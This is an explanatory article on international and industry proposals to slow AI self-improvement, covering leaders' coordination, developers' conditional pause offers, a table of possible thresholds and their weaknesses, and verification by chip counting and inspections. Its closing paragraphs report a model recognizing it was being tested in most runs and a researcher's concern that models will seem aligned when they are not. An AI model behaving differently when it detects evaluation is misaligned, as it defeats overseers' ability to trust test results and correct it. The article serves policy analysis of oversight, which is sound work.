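Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, has become more active than the advisers in Ottawa expected in June. When Norway's prime minister texted him about the September plan, he replied within ten minutes, "Of course. We're in." Zeff, Hinshaw and Parkinson (2026), in *The Group Chat Where World Leaders Are Racing to Create AI Controls*, add that Carney has proposed a global "technology stability" body to help set norms and constraints. The name recalls the Financial Stability Board, which he once chaired. That board coordinates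 financial regulators but relies on its members to turn its standards into law, so a similar body for AI could not itself halt a model.

The chip-making countries are divided. The Netherlands signed both texts and Japan signed the Paris one, but South Korea and Taiwan signed neither. Neither text mentions chips or export controls. The leaders may have wanted to keep cooperation with Washington possible. The coalition that campaigners hope for would need a very different agreement.

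### The developers' own calls for a slowdown

Some leading developers have also asked for a slowdown, provided that their competitors slow down at the same time and that everyone can verify it. According to *Should we pace AI self improvement*, a post on the economics blog Noahpinion, this is known as "pacing" in the American debate, and the main dispute is whether to curb the use of AI to design better AI. Pacing is meant to gain time for other precautions, such as safer biology laboratories and better ways to align AI with human intentions.

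The technology site Stuff reports that Anthropic's leaders want a way to coordinate a global pause on recursive self-improvement, with people outside the companies taking part in the decision. It adds that investment only grew after an open letter in March 2023 asked for a pause on large-scale AI development. The proposed pause was voluntary and had no means of verification. The companies' conditions for pausing are meant to solve this, but they also let each company continue as long as any important rival refuses.

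A skeptic could say that the companies are asking for a pause they don't expect to get. When Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic briefed the UN Security Council in September, they made more modest requests: cooperation, common testing standards and better disclosure of incidents, according to the summary that Aguirre's institute published. Still, a government could test their sincerity by offering them a concrete agreement, which would require something to measure.

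There is no consensus on which signals should lead to closer monitoring, joint action or a pause, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative*. The institute, an American think tank, wants to work out thresholds with developers, evaluators and government safety bodies. The obvious candidates all have weaknesses:

| What to measure | How to check it | Main weakness |
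|---|---|---|
| Computation used for training | Count chips and inspect data centers | Misses progress from better algorithms |
| Computation used by AI research agents | Read the developer's usage records | The same chips also serve customers, and the developer keeps the records |
| Share of research that AI leads | Examine samples of projects | "Lead" has no agreed meaning |
| Speed of progress | Give the same tests to each new model | Models may solve every task or recognize the test |
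| Human review | Count how many changes and warnings people examine | A quick approval counts as much as a careful one |

The figures in the British institute's letter show how much the choice matters. Suppose that research consists of tasks done one after another and that AI finishes the 26% it leads at Anthropic in no time at all. The whole job would then take 74% as long as before, which makes research about 1.35 times as fast:

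1 / (1 − 0.26) ≈ 1.35

METR estimates that models are improving about twice as fast. That estimate and the 26% figure may not cover the same companies, but the 26% also leaves out how much AI speeds up the work that people lead. If an agreement set its threshold at AI leading half of all research, the pace of improvement could double long before it required anyone to slow down.

A useful agreement would therefore need several measurements, including at least one that the developer could not easily alter. Counting chips is the best candidate. Inspectors could combine it with access to usage records and interviews with staff, who would know if the company had quietly moved its agents to another project. The United States and China would both have to let inspectors in, and neither has agreed to do so.

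Governments would also have to decide when the slowdown could end. They could let companies resume once the companies had shown that their models were safe, but the tests for this may be getting less reliable. ai-monitor reports that GPT-6.2 Astra recognized that it was being tested in 85% of the British institute's runs, even though the testers had tried to disguise the tests.

In *Personal Statement on AI Risk*, an OpenAI researcher with more than fifteen years' experience in AI objects to pacing mainly on the grounds that models will increasingly "seem aligned even when they are not". The researcher argues that this will happen because people can no longer observe how models behave when they do not detect that they are being watched. If so, a pause that ended with a good test result might end too early. Developers would need other evidence before resuming, perhaps from methods that examine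 a model's internal workings, and governments would have to decide in advance how much was enough.
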